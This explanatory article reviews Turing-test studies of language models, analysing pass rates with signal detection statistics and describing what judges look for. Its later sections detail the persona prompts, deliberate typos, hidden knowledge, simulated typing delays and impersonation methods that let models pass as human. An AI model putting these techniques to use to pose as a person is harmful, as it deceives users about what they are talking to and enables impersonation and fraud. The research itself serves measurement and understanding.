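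The results may differ partly because GPT-5 is a stronger model and had a better persona. But the Canterbury interrogators also seem to have been better at the task, or to have had an easier one. They recognised GPT-4-Turbo more reliably than Jones and Bergen's participants recognised even ELIZA, which won 17% of its 15-minute games. They came to a laboratory, practised beforehand and played only once, whereas the Prolific workers played several rounds online. They also talked to members of the same university. To separate these explanations, someone would need to test GPT-5 with its persona prompt in the Canterbury laboratory, or test GPT-4-Turbo with its formal student persona on Prolific workers.

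Both teams also claim some support from Turing. Temtsin and colleagues note that he set no time limit and used the man-and-woman game, rather than a fixed 50%, as the standard. They followed his 1952 remark that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines, and excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments.

Jones and Bergen reply that Turing's paper is vague about how to run a test, including who should take part, how much they should know about each other and how experimenters should reward them. They defend their version (three parties, five minutes and ordinary people) as the one most widely regarded as standard. Giunti accepts both the two-party and three-party formats and treats Turing's five minutes as a maximum.

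Temtsin and colleagues interpret Turing better on the time limit, since he mentioned five minutes as part of a prediction rather than as a rule for the test. But they also had to decide details that Turing left open, such as the number of rooms and the practice session, and they concede that they can't be completely certain their test is what he had in mind. Applying his standard would also change the results less than one might expect. The Canterbury men deceived interrogators in 57% of games, compared with 73% for GPT-4.5, 59% for GPT-5 and 56% for LLaMa. The men played only 37 games, so their true success rate could be anywhere between about 41% and 72%, which is too imprecise to show whether GPT-5 and LLaMa do better or worse than people.

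The historical question matters most to anyone claiming that a machine has passed "the" Turing test. The two results are compatible as evidence about deception, because a machine can fail to fool attentive people in a laboratory and still deceive most people in a casual online chat.

### A Finnish test with a prompt written by the model

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in Finland. They expected it to do worse than the models in the American studies because there is much less Finnish than English text to train on, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns in earlier imitation games without AI.

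Participants played on a website where each was an interrogator and a witness at the same time. An interrogator typed one question, which went to both another participant and ChatGPT. The two answers appeared together once both were ready, and the interrogator chose the human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and explained the choice. They could then ask another question, and had to ask at least three before giving a final verdict. Interrogators asked about five questions on average. There was no time limit, and games took between 30 and 100 minutes.

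Of 66 people who registered, 36 completed the experiment. Their final verdicts were right in 17 games and wrong in 16. The researchers counted the other three as undecided because the interrogators had chosen the lowest confidence rating. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the interrogators did no better than chance.

The most interesting difference from Jones and Bergen's study is that the model generated its own prompt. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and asked for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. Their only addition was about the length of answers. The prompt described a relaxed Finn between 18 and 35 who writes briefly, makes small slips and sometimes dodges a question.

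This weakens the idea that a model can pass only if people work out for it how to seem human. GPT-4.5 failed without a persona in 2025, but a year later ChatGPT 5.2 could write a good one for itself. The comparison isn't exact, because the Finnish researchers gave the model a separate step to plan its character, while Jones and Bergen's no-persona models had to start chatting straight away. ChatGPT 5.2 may also have learned from published Turing-test prompts. Even so, someone who wanted to deceive people with it wouldn't have needed special insight into what makes a chatbot seem human.

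The design did help the model in other ways. The one addition to the prompt told it to write an answer about as long as the human's, so interrogators couldn't use length as a clue. They couldn't use speed either, since both answers appeared together. Segersven and Henttonen say they added the length rule to test cultural knowledge and not an artefact of the set-up, but acknowledge that it may have affected the result. A model in an ordinary chat wouldn't have a real person's answer to match.

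Thirty-six games are also too few to show that Finns can't recognise the model. Interrogators were right in 52% of the games where they reached a decision, but their true accuracy could be as high as about 69%. The experiment had no weak opponent, such as ELIZA, to test whether the interrogators could spot an obvious machine.

### Group conversations

Some researchers have removed the interrogator's special role. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes the Turing Game, in which two people and a machine share one chat and anyone can question anyone. The people win only if both identify the machine, so they have a reason to cooperate. But the shared chat also lets the machine side with one person against the other, which it can't do in separate conversations.

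In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) tried out a group test with 17 people and 19 AI agents. The software put them into chat rooms of four without telling them how many were human. After three minutes of open conversation, everyone, including the AI agents, had to name the humans in the room.

Human participants had an accuracy of 72%, compared with 47% for the AI agents. Di Maio and colleagues say an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans and nobody else, and they put the score for random guessing at 12.5%. By that measure, people did very well. But the researchers also report that people found only about two thirds of the humans, and that half of those they named as human were AIs.

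If the 72% refers to verdicts on individual participants, as an accuracy figure usually does, it is weak evidence that people were good at the task, because someone who called every participant an AI would also score 72%. Half of all "human" verdicts were wrong, so the number of AIs mistaken for humans equals the number of humans correctly identified. Adding the humans mistaken for AIs gives a total number of errors equal to the number of humans. Calling every participant an AI would produce the same number of errors.

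The AIs were also weak by the standards of 2026. The 19 agents ran on four small models that anyone can download, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. They sent about three and a half times as many messages as people did, and their messages were more than three times as long as people's, which averaged about five words. The agents often passed as human despite writing so much, but a group test with a stronger and terser model could turn out very differently.

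### Impersonating a particular person

In the tests so far, the machine could pose as any plausible human. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had it imitate the paper's lead author in front of people who knew him. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, his autobiography, a personality profile and a description of his writing style. For each reply, the software also searched about 434,000 messages from his past conversations and added relevant passages to the prompt.

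The researchers first ran the game with groups of three people who knew each other well. One was the interrogator, one was the target, and the third pretended to be the target. They had up to ten minutes to discuss an imaginary problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. Interrogators identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not significantly better than chance.

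When the lead author played against the AI, his friends and colleagues correctly chose him in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten further rounds, the AI played against one of his friends, with both pretending to be him, and interrogators chose the AI in seven. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The second raises the possibility that a model with a person's old messages can impersonate them better than their friends can, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

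The format made impersonation easier than it would often be in real life. The set topic was partly meant to stop interrogators from asking about things only the target would know, such as what they had given him for his birthday. All three players also shared one chat, so an impersonator could read the target's messages and copy their tone.

In this experiment, the researchers gave the model instructions for writing like the author, without mentioning deception, a rival, an interrogator or a game to win. They then used its writing in a situation where the imitation would mislead someone. The model therefore caused false beliefs without being told to fool anyone.

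### Which models do these results cover?

ChatGPT 5.2, from late 2025, appears to be the newest model in a published live test with human interrogators. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) covers models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but uses AI systems as the judges. The live results are for models that AI companies have since replaced with more capable ones. Greater capability alone doesn't guarantee that the newer models deceive people at least as well. GPT-4.5, for example, did no better than ELIZA when it had no character to play.

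## When does a pass rate show that judges cannot tell?

In 2024, interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of its two-party games. In the 15-minute three-party games, interrogators picked LLaMa over a real person 56% of the time. These similar figures mean different things. Jones and Bergen write that a model with a good two-party score "might be easily mistaken for a human", while one that wins half its three-party games is indistinguishable from a human.

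In a three-party test, an interrogator who sees no difference between the witnesses has to guess, so the AI wins half the time. In a two-party test, an AI that interrogators couldn't tell from a person would pass as often as people do, which was 67% of the time in 2024.

Jones and Bergen chose 50% as the pass mark in that study because interrogators who call a machine human half the time do no better than chance in the games with machines. They can still do better than chance across all games. Interrogators were right in 67% of the games with people and 46% of the games with GPT-4, so with equal numbers of each they would have been right 56.5% of the time.

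### Converting a two-party result

Psychologists face this problem whenever they ask people for yes-or-no judgments, and they handle it with signal detection theory. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of radiologists, who in the 1940s turned out to classify the same X-rays differently, partly because some needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal. A radiologist with a low threshold finds more disease but also raises more false alarms, without being any better at reading X-rays.

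The theory treats an interrogator's impression of how human a witness seems as a single number. If people seem more human than machines, their numbers are higher on average, but impressions vary between conversations and the two ranges overlap. In a two-party test, the interrogator says "human" if the number is above her own threshold, which is low if she is trusting and high if she is suspicious. In a three-party test, she compares two numbers and picks the witness with the higher one, so her threshold doesn't matter. She may still favour the left-hand window, a habit that *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* calls position bias, but this doesn't help an AI that appears on each side equally often.

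The distance between the two average impressions, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It is zero if people and machines make the same impression on average. If impressions follow a bell curve and vary as much for machines as for people, d′ follows from the two pass rates:

d′ = z(human pass rate) − z(AI pass rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The expected interrogator accuracy in a three-party test is then

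accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ turns a position back into a share. The √2 is there because the difference between two impressions varies more than a single impression does. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives it on the assumption that the two impressions are independent.

Jones and Bergen don't make this conversion, so these figures are new calculations from their published percentages. Pass rates of 67% for people and 54% for GPT-4 correspond to z-scores of 0.44 and 0.10, which makes d′ about 0.34. Dividing by √2 gives 0.24, and Φ(0.24) is about 60%. In a three-party test, the same interrogators should have picked the real person about 60% of the time, and GPT-4 would have won about 40% of its games. For the best GPT-4 prompt of 2023, which passed 49.7% of the time against 66% for people, the predicted win rate is 38%.

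In the student replication, GPT-4o had a pass rate of 77% and people had one of 71%, so GPT-4o's d′ is negative (−0.19). The formula converts this to an interrogator accuracy of about 45%, which means a win rate of about 55% for GPT-4o.

ELIZA played in both formats, so its results offer a rough check on the method. The method converts its 22% pass rate in 2024 to a win rate of 20%. When Jones and Bergen ran three-party games with other Prolific workers, ELIZA won 27% of the short games and 17% of the long ones. The conversion seems about right, at least for a weak machine.

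By the same formula, GPT-4 would pass more often with more trusting interrogators. With d′ fixed at 0.34, it would pass 37% of the time with interrogators who accepted half of all real people as human, and 69% of the time with interrogators who accepted 80%.

The weakest assumption is that impressions of people and machines vary equally. Stanislaw and Todorov call it "particularly suspect" and point out that yes-or-no answers alone are not enough to test it. It may well be wrong here, because the human witnesses were all different people while the model always played the same character. If impressions of people varied one and a half times as much as impressions of the model, the predicted accuracy against GPT-4 would rise only slightly, to 62%, but GPT-4o's predicted win rate would fall from 55% to 48%, so it would no longer have a lead. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that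 an interrogator in a three-party test has to divide her time between two conversations.

Chance also adds uncertainty: with about 100 games on each side, the predicted accuracy against GPT-4 could be anywhere from 50% to 69%. Jones and Bergen report that people passed significantly more often than GPT-4, with a p-value of 0.017. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true pass rates were equal, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.) A standard comparison of the counts implied by their percentages, 68 passes in 101 games and 54 in 100, gives a p-value of about 0.05. GPT-4 was probably still distinguishable from people in 2024, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

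### Passing because nobody found a difference

In the three-party studies, a model passes if its win rate isn't significantly below 50%. This criterion is awkward because a model can meet it more easily in a careless experiment than in a careful one, and in a small study a real difference will often not be significant. Jones and Bergen acknowledge the problem and rely on the ELIZA check to address it.

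The ELIZA check shows that not everyone was guessing, but some people may have been. ELIZA won 27% of its five-minute games with Prolific workers. If attentive interrogators always recognised it, 55% of the verdicts were random guesses. The true share is probably much lower, because some interrogators had reasons to think ELIZA was human. But if half of the interrogators guess and the other half are right 60% of the time, overall accuracy is only 55%.

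ELIZA is also so easy to recognise that a small study is enough to show that interrogators can tell it from a human. It played 60 games with the students. Over 60 games, interrogators with a true accuracy of 80% would almost certainly do significantly better than chance, but interrogators with a true accuracy of 60% would fail to do so more than half the time. The ELIZA check therefore shows that a study can detect a large difference between witnesses, but not whether it can detect a small one.

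GPT-5 and LLaMa each played about 150 games in the 15-minute study. If interrogators' true accuracy had been 55%, a one-sided test for accuracy above chance, at the usual 5% level, would have missed it 69% of the time with that many games. Reducing that risk to 20% would take about 620 games.

The range of win rates consistent with each result is more informative. The intervals below come from the published counts. The last column gives the highest interrogator accuracy within each interval.

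| AI witness with persona | Wins | Win rate | 95% interval | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 5 minutes, both groups | 185 of 254 | 73% | 67–78% | 33% |
| GPT-5, 15 minutes | 89 of 150 | 59% | 51–67% | 49% |
| LLaMa, 15 minutes | 84 of 151 | 56% | 48–63% | 52% |
| LLaMa, 5 minutes, students | 49 of 108 | 45% | 36–55% | 64% |

LLaMa passed in both of its rows, but its pass in the 15-minute study is more convincing. The students may have been able to pick the real person as often as 64% of the time, which would be a useful ability, while the interrogators in the 15-minute study can hardly have been better than chance. A study of 150 games would usually fail to detect an accuracy of 55%, but LLaMa would very rarely win 84 of those games if that were the true accuracy. The study's low power was a good reason to worry beforehand, but it matters less now that LLaMa has won more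 than half of its games.

Researchers could decide in advance on the highest accuracy at which judges would still count as unable to pick out the human, such as 55%, and pass a system only if the whole interval lies below it. GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMa in the longer games would meet that standard, but LLaMa in the student games would not.

For the student games, the counts are also more reliable than the printed statistics. Jones and Bergen test whether LLaMa's 49 wins in 108 games are below 50%, with a z-score of −0.961, and whether they are above 50%, with a z-score of −0.193. The counts match the first z-score, but the p-value printed beside it is 0.08, and a z-score of −0.961 corresponds to about 0.17 in a one-sided test. None of these figures is significant, so LLaMa passes by the published criterion either way.

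The intervals in the table treat all games as independent, although some share a participant. In the five-minute studies, each interrogator met GPT-4.5 only once, so its 254 verdicts came from 254 different people. But each participant also served as a human witness in four rounds, and one unusually dull person could have lost several games to the AI. Two games with the same interrogator aren't independent either, because someone gullible is likely to be gullible both times. The true intervals are therefore probably somewhat wider. That makes no practical difference to GPT-4.5, but GPT-5's interval starts at 51%, and even slight widening could bring it down to 50%. Jones and Bergen call GPT-5's lead over people marginal.

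Segersven and Henttonen avoided part of this problem in their Finnish experiment. Their 36 interrogators made 178 assessments: 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. They gave each interrogator a score, with zero for chance, and tested the average of the 36 scores instead of treating the assessments as 178 separate results. The average was −0.03, which doesn't differ significantly from zero. Given how much the scores varied, the true average could be anywhere from about −0.21 to 0.15. At the top of that range, right answers would outnumber wrong ones by 15 percentage points, so the interrogators may have had a fair amount of skill even though ChatGPT 5.2 passed.

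### Why 73% is not indistinguishable

GPT-4.5's win rate was significantly above 50%, so its result doesn't depend on failing to find a difference from chance. Jones and Bergen rightly treat beating 50% as a stronger test of the model, but the result also means that interrogators were responding to a real difference between the witnesses.

Interrogators correctly identified ELIZA as the machine in 77% of its games. They mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games, so reversing their verdicts would have identified it correctly at the same rate. They therefore separated GPT-4.5 from people almost as consistently as they separated ELIZA from people, but usually chose the wrong one as the human.

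In signal detection terms, the judges had a d′ of about −0.86 for GPT-4.5. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values to chance or to people mixing up the responses, for example by saying "yes" when they mean "no". Chance can't explain 185 wins in 254 games, and a mix-up is unlikely because the same judges usually identified ELIZA correctly. More plausibly, the judges' ideas about how people and machines write were out of date or wrong.

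Jones and Bergen accept that a significant difference might suggest the model has failed a test of indistinguishability, but reply that real people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed as witnesses, one might regularly win because of her personality or writing style, and nobody would conclude that she wasn't human. To win regularly, a model only has to seem more human than most of the people it competes against, just as it might write better poems than most people.

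This reply rebuts the idea that a score above 50% counts as a failure. It doesn't show that GPT-4.5 falls within the normal human range, because nobody has measured that range. If interrogators always chose the more convincing witness, a person who won 73% of the time would be more convincing than 73% of people, which isn't unusual. But verdicts also depend on luck, which pulls everyone's win rate towards 50%, so a person with a true win rate of 73% would have to be more convincing than an even larger share of people. Researchers could find out how large that share is by pairing human witnesses with each other for many rounds, without telling the interrogators that both are human.

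The distinction matters less for measuring deception. GPT-4.5 was better at deceiving people, but less like a person, than the claim that they "cannot tell" suggests.

### The people on the other side

A win rate in a three-party test also depends on how the human witnesses behave. In the five-minute games, a typical witness sent about four messages. Someone who was tired, distracted or slow to type could easily send four replies that revealed almost nothing. Jones and Bergen didn't measure how hard the witnesses tried, and unlike the model, the witnesses had no character to play.

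If a quarter of the human witnesses made so little effort that they lost every game, and the AI was evenly matched with the rest, the AI would win 62.5% of the time, more than GPT-5 did. For the AI to reach GPT-4.5's 73% in the same way, almost half of the human witnesses would have to lose every game, which is hard to believe given that people beat ELIZA in 77% of its games. Poor human performance could therefore explain GPT-5's small lead, but probably not all of GPT-4.5's.

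However, trying harder might not make people a better standard of comparison. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that the game makes human players behave as they think they should to seem normal, rather than as they normally would. A witness who swears or makes a deliberate typo to prove he is human is also performing. On this view, even an AI that perfectly matched the human witnesses would have matched people's idea of a normal person, which varies between groups. Kabbach also thinks that interrogators and witnesses must share roughly the same idea of normal for the result to mean anything, and that an open-ended test can't guarantee this.

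Kabbach expected models such as ChatGPT to fail because their makers train them to be exceptionally correct, while ordinary people make mistakes. The persona prompts avoided this problem by telling models to write casually and show less knowledge. But his point about the human players still applies. GPT-4.5's 73% pass rate came from comparisons with strangers who were trying, to an unknown degree, to look human for a few minutes, not with people talking as they would to their friends.

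### Looking for the human or looking for the AI

The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's three-party test had to pick the human. Picking the AI would logically be the same task, because identifying one witness also identifies the other. But *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) found that people aren't equally good at the two tasks.

Each of the 3,824 participants read one short story about a social situation, such as a lie or a misunderstanding, and two written answers to a question about it. A person had written one answer, and GPT-4 or GPT-5 had written the other. Participants had to find either the human's answer or the AI's, and they couldn't just look for a mistake because both answers were correct.

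With GPT-5's answers, people looking for the AI were correct about 65% of the time (d′ = 0.77), and people looking for the human about 55% of the time (d′ = 0.27). The older GPT-4 was easier to recognise, at about 75% and 71% respectively. These d′ values describe a choice between two texts, so they aren't on the same scale as GPT-4's 0.34 in the conversion above.

The 55% was significantly better than chance because Zhao and colleagues had 960 judgments for each version of the question. With 150 judgments, they would probably have found no significant difference from chance, and GPT-5 would have passed. Asking people to find the AI would have made a pass much less likely, even with the same texts.

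The texts also contained far more evidence than people used. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between a failure of encoding, in which the texts hold no information about who wrote them, and a failure of readout, in which the judge doesn't use the information that is there. A simple statistical model based on twelve features, including length, punctuation and typing errors, distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. GPT-5, acting as a judge, was right about 85% of the time with either version of the question. People did badly mainly because they didn't use the available evidence, such as GPT-5's heavier punctuation.

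As a judge, GPT-4 responded to a real difference between human and AI answers but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as GPT-4.5's interrogators had. It relied mostly on length, and its own answers were longer than people's. When Zhao and colleagues asked it to find the AI's answer, it tended to choose the longer one and did better than chance. It also tended to choose the longer one when they asked for the human's answer, and was wrong about 70% of the time.

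These percentages don't carry over to live tests. The participants read finished answers and couldn't ask questions, and nobody had told the models to pass as human. Typing errors and punctuation were among the best clues for identifying GPT-5's answers, and a persona prompt can change both.

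## What do judges look for, and how do the personas supply it?

Turing imagined interrogators asking about arithmetic, chess and poetry. In the five-minute three-party games, Jones and Bergen found questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Interrogators made small talk in 61%, asking what the witness did for a living or had done that day. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences, or tested the witness's sense of humour. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human, and in 13% they checked whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the screen. These figures overlap because an interrogator could try several approaches in one game. Workers recruited through Prolific were more likely than students to ask about emotions or to invite the witness to say something taboo, while students set more logic and maths problems.

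The interrogators also gave reasons for their verdicts. The most common type, at 27%, was linguistic style, such as a typo or a casual phrase. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as whether a witness kept avoiding questions. Many interrogators had only a gut feeling and wrote things like "can just tell".

In the two-party games, style was also the most common type of reason judges gave, at 35% in Jones and Bergen's 2023 study and 43% in their 2024 experiment. Social and emotional traits, such as personality and humour, came second at 27% and 24%. Judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in 23% of games in 2023, 13% in 2024 and 12% in the later study. They made small talk in 27%, 36% and 61%.

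These trends are only rough. A three-party game contains two conversations, so an interrogator has more chances to try any given approach. People sorted the questions and reasons into categories in the first two studies, while GPT-4o sorted them in the third. The categories also leave room for judgement. Two people who sorted the same 100 games in 2024 agreed on about two thirds of the question labels and only half of the reason labels.

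The reasons judges give for their verdicts may not be the real ones. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cautions that these reports suggest, but don't establish, that style causes the verdicts. A judge who decides on instinct may mention a typo because it is easy to point to. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who looked for AI-generated group discussions gave similar explanations. Of 199 responses, 82.5% mentioned a feature of style and 14% mentioned length. These are also self-reports, so they could share the same bias.

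### The winning character

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, March 2025) includes the persona prompt that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa used. Most of the prompt's features match something that interrogators had mentioned in earlier studies.

The character is 19, likes video games and internet culture, and is slightly nerdy, introverted and calm. In 2023, interrogators often identified models by their lack of personality or their excessive politeness and helpfulness. A quiet teenager has a personality and wouldn't be expected to be especially helpful. The character's age and temperament also excuse dull or evasive answers, much as the chatbot Eugene Goostman's supposed age and nationality excused its mistakes in 2014.

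Most of the character's replies are supposed to be shorter than five words. People expect chatbots to write too much, and a short reply also gives the interrogator less to examine. The character leaves out apostrophes and the full stop at the end of a message, and uses some slang, because people expect a machine to write formally and correctly.

The character doesn't know much about the world and speaks only English. In the three-party games, a witness's lack of knowledge was among the reasons that most often led to a correct verdict. One interrogator chose the human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know." A language model can answer most general questions, so it has to hide its knowledge to benefit from the expectation that an AI would know the answer.

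The character also makes little effort to convince anyone that it is human, because interrogators in 2023 had treated trying too hard as a sign of a machine. For a similar reason, it only sometimes asks questions back. One interrogator in the three-party study complained that a witness "always asks question back".

Several of the instructions limit others. The character uses slang, but not constantly, and is subdued but still takes part in the conversation. Interrogators in 2023 had given contradictory reasons for calling a witness an AI: it was too formal or too informal, too wordy or too brief, and its spelling was too good or unconvincingly bad. Jones and Bergen concluded that no single style would convince everyone. The Dragon prompt described a sassier character who swore and made spelling mistakes, but it also listed dated slang to avoid and told the model not to overdo the abbreviations,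 especially at the start.

### News, a city and a typing speed

A convincing style doesn't help a witness that gets the year wrong. The prompt therefore included major news from November 2024 to March 2025 and the songs at the top of the charts. It also included facts that the human participants would know, which for Prolific workers were the task's title, its expected length of 50 minutes and the payment of $13.75.

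At the start of each game, the software gave the model one of the 100 most common male or female names in the US, a city and a list of languages. For the students, the city was always San Diego. For the Prolific workers, the software chose American cities at random, favouring those with more past visitors to the website and those where people were likely to be awake. Before each message, the software also gave the model the local time and the time left in the game. If the interrogator asked about the weather, the model was supposed to make an educated guess.

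The models without a persona had this information too, so it can't explain why they did so much worse. Their prompt even told them to keep most messages under 30 characters, but this general advice to be brief was evidently not enough. The persona added a stricter length limit, a character and an informal style.

The delay before each AI message imitated a person reading, thinking and typing. In seconds, it was approximately

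delay = 1 + 0.3 × (characters in the reply) + 0.03 × (characters in the previous message) + thinking time

The 0.3 represents typing, at about 40 words a minute, and the 0.03 represents reading. Both vary randomly by about a tenth from message to message. The thinking time comes from a gamma distribution with parameters 2.5 and 0.25, so most pauses are fairly short and a few are much longer.

Suppose Dana types "what did you have for lunch?", which has 28 characters, and the model replies "cold pasta, dont judge", which has 22. The minimum delay is 1 second, typing takes 6.6 seconds and reading takes 0.8. The thinking time averages 0.6 seconds if the 0.25 is the distribution's scale, as it would be in the usual functions of Python, the language in which the site was written. Dana then waits about nine seconds. (If the 0.25 is a rate instead, the thinking time averages ten seconds and the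 total is about 18.)

The formula makes long answers slow. A reply of 300 characters, the longest the site allowed, would take over a minute and a half, nearly a third of a five-minute game. A model that writes a few words at a time can have a much livelier conversation.

In a 1952 broadcast quoted by Kabbach, Turing had already given waiting before answering and making spelling mistakes as examples of permitted tricks. The timing seems to have worked in the 2023 study, which used earlier versions of the formula. Interrogators cited slow replies as a reason for a "human" verdict about equally often for people and for machines. But an artificial delay can also backfire. In *AI or Human?* (2025), 34 participants judged whether a person or an AI was operating a robot, and the AI's replies had an added delay to mimic human response times. Participants marked "Response too slow" as a reason 53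 times for the AI and 37 times for the human operator.

### Which features matter?

The winning persona clearly helped as a whole, but no published three-party study has changed its features one at a time, so most of the evidence about individual features comes from smaller or less direct comparisons.

In 2023, Jones and Bergen compared three pairs of prompts that differed only in how many spelling and grammar errors the model was supposed to make. The table gives the pass rates, with the number of games in brackets.

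| Prompt | More errors | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| A sardonic character | Few: 24% (90) | None: 20% (90) |
| First version of Dragon's character | Many: 39% (90) | Some: 12% (16) |
| Dragon's character | Some: 50% (854) | Few: 35% (57) |

More errors went with a higher pass rate in all three comparisons, but the evidence is weak. The first difference could easily be chance, and the second depends on a prompt with only 16 games. The third is harder to explain by chance, but Dragon mostly faced first-time interrogators, who were easier to fool. Informality also seems to help only up to a point, since the edits that turned Sierra, the prompt with many errors, into Dragon made it less informal.

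Temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, had no consistent effect. Dragon did much worse at a lower setting, but GPT-4 with an early version of the sardonic character passed 29% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, 35% at 0.5 and 31% at 1. The differences between these three rates are small enough to be chance.

León-Domínguez, Flores-Flores and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness*, varied the character's personality. They translated the Sierra prompt into Spanish, added Mexican slang and local news, and created three young women from Monterrey for GPT-4o to play. Each of 102 students chatted with all three for five minutes. The students judged the disagreeable Valentina human 52% of the time, the neutral Emilia 57% and the agreeable Camila 64%.

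The order fits the title's claim that agreeableness makes a model more likely to pass, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.233). A final question, which asked the students to name the most human of the three, gave better evidence. Camila got 49 votes, Valentina 30 and Emilia 23, a spread that would be unlikely if all three had seemed equally human. But Valentina, the disagreeable character, came second, so the characters didn't simply seem more human the more agreeable they were. A distinct personality may matter more than a pleasant one, although Valentina's lead over Emilia could be chance.

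Camila wasn't entirely sweet, since her prompt rated her four out of five for finding fault with others and for being cold and aloof. The three characters also had their own backstories, which could have affected the votes. Because the experiment had no human witnesses, it can't show whether Camila would have seemed as human as a real student.

Another approach is to train a model to write more like a person, instead of relying on a prompt for the style. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, started from transcripts of Jones and Bergen's three-party games. They kept the 557 games in which both conversations had at least 50 words, and had GPT-5 guess which witness was human in each and explain its choice. They drew a list of traits from these explanations and later cut it to 16. GPT-5 then scored every witness on each trait, and a simple statistical model learned how to weight the traits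 to tell people from machines. It was right about 77% of the time, compared with 55% for the interrogators in the same games.

Short, casual replies were the strongest sign of a person, with a weight of 1.37. Small typos and uneven punctuation had a weight of 0.71, and lowercase typing had 0.47. Slang (−0.22), playful humour (−0.31) and natural follow-up questions (−0.43) had negative weights, although one might expect them to seem human. This means that if two witnesses were otherwise alike, the one who used more slang was more likely to be a machine.

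This suggests that the personas overdid some human habits, but the weights don't prove it, because the AI witnesses also included models without a persona and ELIZA, which turns much of what people type into questions. The traits also overlap, so the weight of one depends on which others are on the list.

Hasan and colleagues used the weights to score thousands of artificial conversations between doctors and patients, and trained models to prefer the more human-looking ones. They tested one, a version of the small model Qwen2.5-14B, with 69 people who played doctors. Each chatted with two AI patients at a time and rated which seemed more human. Both AIs played the same biography, so the prompt could not explain the difference in style. The trained version scored 61.8%, the original 53.6% and GPT-4o-mini 34.3%.

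Every opponent was another AI, and a hesitant choice counted as only part of a win, so these are not win rates in the usual sense. The trained version's lead over the original is also modest given about 200 comparisons each. But the study supports Jones and Bergen's argument that developers could build the behaviour into a model. The training had its largest effect on brevity, which 22 of the 55 participants who later explained how they had judged the patients mentioned.

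Researchers have also tried a similar approach outside the Turing test. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), AI members of a group chat wrote casual messages of 1 to 20 words, sometimes in lowercase, at irregular intervals. Fifteen people in a pilot study rated them as highly humanlike. This supports the combination of features but doesn't show whether any particular one helped.

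### How a machine can seem more human than a person

Jones and Bergen point out that interrogators can't observe humanness directly, so interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AI behave. A machine such as GPT-4.5 can therefore beat a real person by fitting their idea of a person better or their idea of an AI less well.

For example, suppose an interrogator believes that one person in 20 would be rude in such a game, but only one chatbot in 200. She should then treat rudeness as strong evidence of a human, even though most people aren't rude, because people are ten times as likely as chatbots to show it. Suppose she also believes that half of all people would give a polite, complete answer, but nearly every chatbot would. Chatbots are then about twice as likely to give such an answer, so a real person who gives one looks less human.

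Some interrogators who judged ELIZA human reasoned in roughly this way. One chose it because "they were sarcastic", and another wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude". A third noticed that ELIZA wasn't helping and thought an AI wouldn't know how to be unhelpful. People who are used to polite chatbots can mistake ELIZA's stock replies for deliberate sarcasm or rudeness.

Rudeness doesn't always work, though. In another game, the interrogator rejected the real person and picked ELIZA with 87% confidence, explaining, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile." The same behaviour can help or hurt a witness depending on who is judging, which explains why the complaints about style in 2023 were contradictory.

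If this account is right, some of the signs people rely on will mislead them, and two studies found this for informal language. In 2023, interrogators who judged an AI witness human often cited its informal tone, but they rarely gave that reason when they correctly identified a person. In the Finnish experiment, Segersven and Henttonen found that interrogators relied mainly on language in 58 of their 178 assessments. Among those 58, the share of wrong answers was 35 percentage points higher than the share of right ones. For example, one interrogator asked what the witnesses would tell their ten-year-old selves, and preferred an answer with a missing comma and a colloquial word form to one that recommended buying Bitcoin at 18. People do write informally, but a model with the right prompt can do so more consistently than the person it is up against.

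Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this may sound like mere tricks, but reply that tricks can't be enough on their own, because a winning model has to seem more human than most of the real people it competes with. Their own account doesn't quite support this. If interrogators rely heavily on style, and real people don't write in the style interrogators expect, style could decide many games.

A better argument is that a model must also be able to give sensible answers to unpredictable questions while staying in character, which GPT-3.5 apparently could not do when it played Dragon's character in 2023. The informal style probably accounts for much of a model's success in persuading judges, but only if its answers don't reveal that it is a model.

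### As expectations change

If a verdict depends on what people think AI is like, results should change as that idea changes, even if the models and prompts stay the same. Jones and Bergen draw this conclusion and expect that the change could be quick.

There are already signs that interrogators are learning to spot the personas. In 2023, some recognised a persona they had met before. In 2024, common reasons for calling a witness an AI were that it seemed to be forcing a persona or was too informal, the opposite of the stiffness people associate with chatbots. Interrogators made the same complaints about real people. Once enough people see missing apostrophes and lowercase slang as signs of an AI posing as a human, those who naturally type that way will find it harder to prove they are human.

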